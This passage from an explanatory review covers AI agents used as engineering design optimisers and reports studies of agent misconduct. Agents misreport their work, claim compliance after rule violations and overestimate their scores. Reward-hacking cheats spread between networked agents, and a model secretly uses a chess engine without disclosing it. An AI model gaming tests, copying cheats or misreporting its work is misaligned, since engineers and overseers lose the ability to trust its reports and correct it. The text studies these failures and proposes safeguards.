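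### Can engineers trust an agent's account of its work?

A classical optimiser returns a design and a score, while an agent can also give an explanation, which is useful when it is correct. In *AutoEnergyDesign*, the agent had to write down what it expected from each change before running the simulation. Separate software recorded the outcome, so anyone can compare it with the agent's prediction.

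The comparison showed that some of the agent's explanations were wrong. After its 750 kW heat pump fell short, the agent wrote that "800 kW is the minimum heat pump size" because of the demand for cooling. But that demand never exceeds 664 kW. The heat pump also had to make hot water, sometimes in the same hours, and solar collectors could have heated some of that water. The best design includes them and needs only a 700 kW heat pump. The agent never tested its conclusion again. This run and another with the same mistake ended with designs that cost about €136,000 more than the best one.

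An agent may also say that a bad design is good. In 39 sessions of *CausalGame*, agents declared success although their drones' measured survival was well below the target.

The agents in *OWE-Bench* overestimated their work more systematically. The benchmark's scale runs from 0 for the starting design to 100 for an estimate of what is achievable. Finished work scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the practice cases the agents had seen. When the researchers asked each model to predict its hidden scores, the models guessed an average of 21 points too high.

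More checking did not help, because the agents checked their work against the same practice cases. On two of the tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished runs another hour and told some agents to test every change and keep only improvements. Those agents handed in their old work unchanged more often (18% of the time, compared with 3%), but they scored no better. As with Drela's first airfoil, the problem was which conditions the tests covered. In the concrete-building task, where the hidden buildings resembled the practice ones, scores fell by at most about 3 points.

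Practice scores were more useful for comparing designs. Picking the best of eight attempts by practice score gave about half the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. An engineer can therefore take an agent's tests as some evidence that one design is better than another, but should not rely on the predicted performance.

An agent's reports are least reliable when it has broken a rule. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine the final reports from 178 runs with violations. In 60 of them the agent claimed to have complied, and in another 49 it described what it had done without calling it a violation. The agent disclosed the violation in only 67 reports, and most of those also included an attempt to justify it.

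### When one agent copies another

Engineers increasingly use several agents that share their results. Like a genetic algorithm, these agents can copy features from successful designs. A genetic algorithm discards designs that break a constraint, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents may copy those designs too.

His agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

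| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. After reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this. The teammate's code may also show agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

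Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks, with one agent set up to cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, but only 12% were when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite the warnings. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

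The effect did not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often this would start without a planted cheat among agents designing buildings or aircraft.

### Who is to blame?

Engineers usually blame a gamed design on how they set the problem, as Krakovna and colleagues do in machine learning. People disagree about whether it still makes sense to blame the problem setup when the system can understand what the user meant.

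*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Minh Hoang, 2026) defends a version of the traditional view with a small chess experiment. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure "your ability" to beat a strong chess program, and that only a win would score. In all 20 games the model used a chess engine to choose its moves, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

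But a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang therefore defined ability as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines. The model then played five games without an engine and lost them all. Hoang next tested 41 shorter wordings three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten new games each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three other wordings stopped it in all ten games, and with the fifth the model used an engine in three games.

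These are small samples. A model that still used the engine in 45% of games would play five games without it about once in 20 tries. But the change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that a fair test should separate the two. Hoang also concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

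In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that an experimenter can try many wordings and see which one works, but a user has to know beforehand that the system will do what they intend. An engineer who needs 41 attempts to describe a comfortable office gains little from an agent that understands English. The model's final answer also didn't mention the engine, so a user who read only that answer would not have learned there was a misunderstanding to correct.

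Hoang's explanation fits the chess games better than most of the other experiments. Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade the cheat, and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often wrote down the rule before breaking it, so clearer wording would probably not have stopped them. But whoever orders an agent to recruit 50 patients when only 30 qualify is also at fault, even if the agent should have reported that the target was impossible. Developers who leave the answers within an agent's reach are at fault too, since Thaman showed that they can prevent most exploits with little downside.

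The distinction also affects what engineers should do next. If the agent misunderstood the task, they should rewrite the instructions. If it understood the instructions but ignored them, they need to enforce them with software or use a different model.

### Which engineering lessons carry over?

An agent needs hard constraints for the same reason a classical optimiser does. If it is minimising cost and the penalty is too small, it will choose an undersized heat pump. Hidden test conditions and independent models also remain useful, because neither depends on how the search produced the design.

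Limiting the design variables is no longer enough. Engineers also have to decide which files the agent can read, which it can change, and what it can see of other agents' work. The safest arrangement is to run the simulator and grader on a separate machine and allow the agent only to submit designs and receive results.

A written instruction is weaker than a constraint because it only makes the agent less likely to propose an unacceptable design. But an instruction can cover things the simulator does not calculate, such as the risk of burst pipes in the Smart Buildings Challenge. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents followed users' stated rules more than 90% of the time, even under pressure. That rate would be poor for a safety limit, but stating the requirement is still better than leaving it out.

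With an agent, engineers can also infer less about the next run from checking one. Many classical optimisers give the same result when engineers repeat a search with the same settings and random seed. In *BAITBENCH*, the same agent took the shortcut in some runs and not in others, on tasks with the same structure. *AutoEnergyDesign* reported thirty clean runs, but an agent that tampers in almost 10% of runs could still produce that result.

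Finally, an agent can point out that the problem is badly specified, which no classical optimiser can do. It could say that the roof is too small for 2,000 square metres of panels, or ask whether anyone will be working in the office at 16 °C. Engineers lose this benefit if they forbid the agent to raise such concerns. *AutoEnergyDesign* instructed its agent never to ask questions or stop early.
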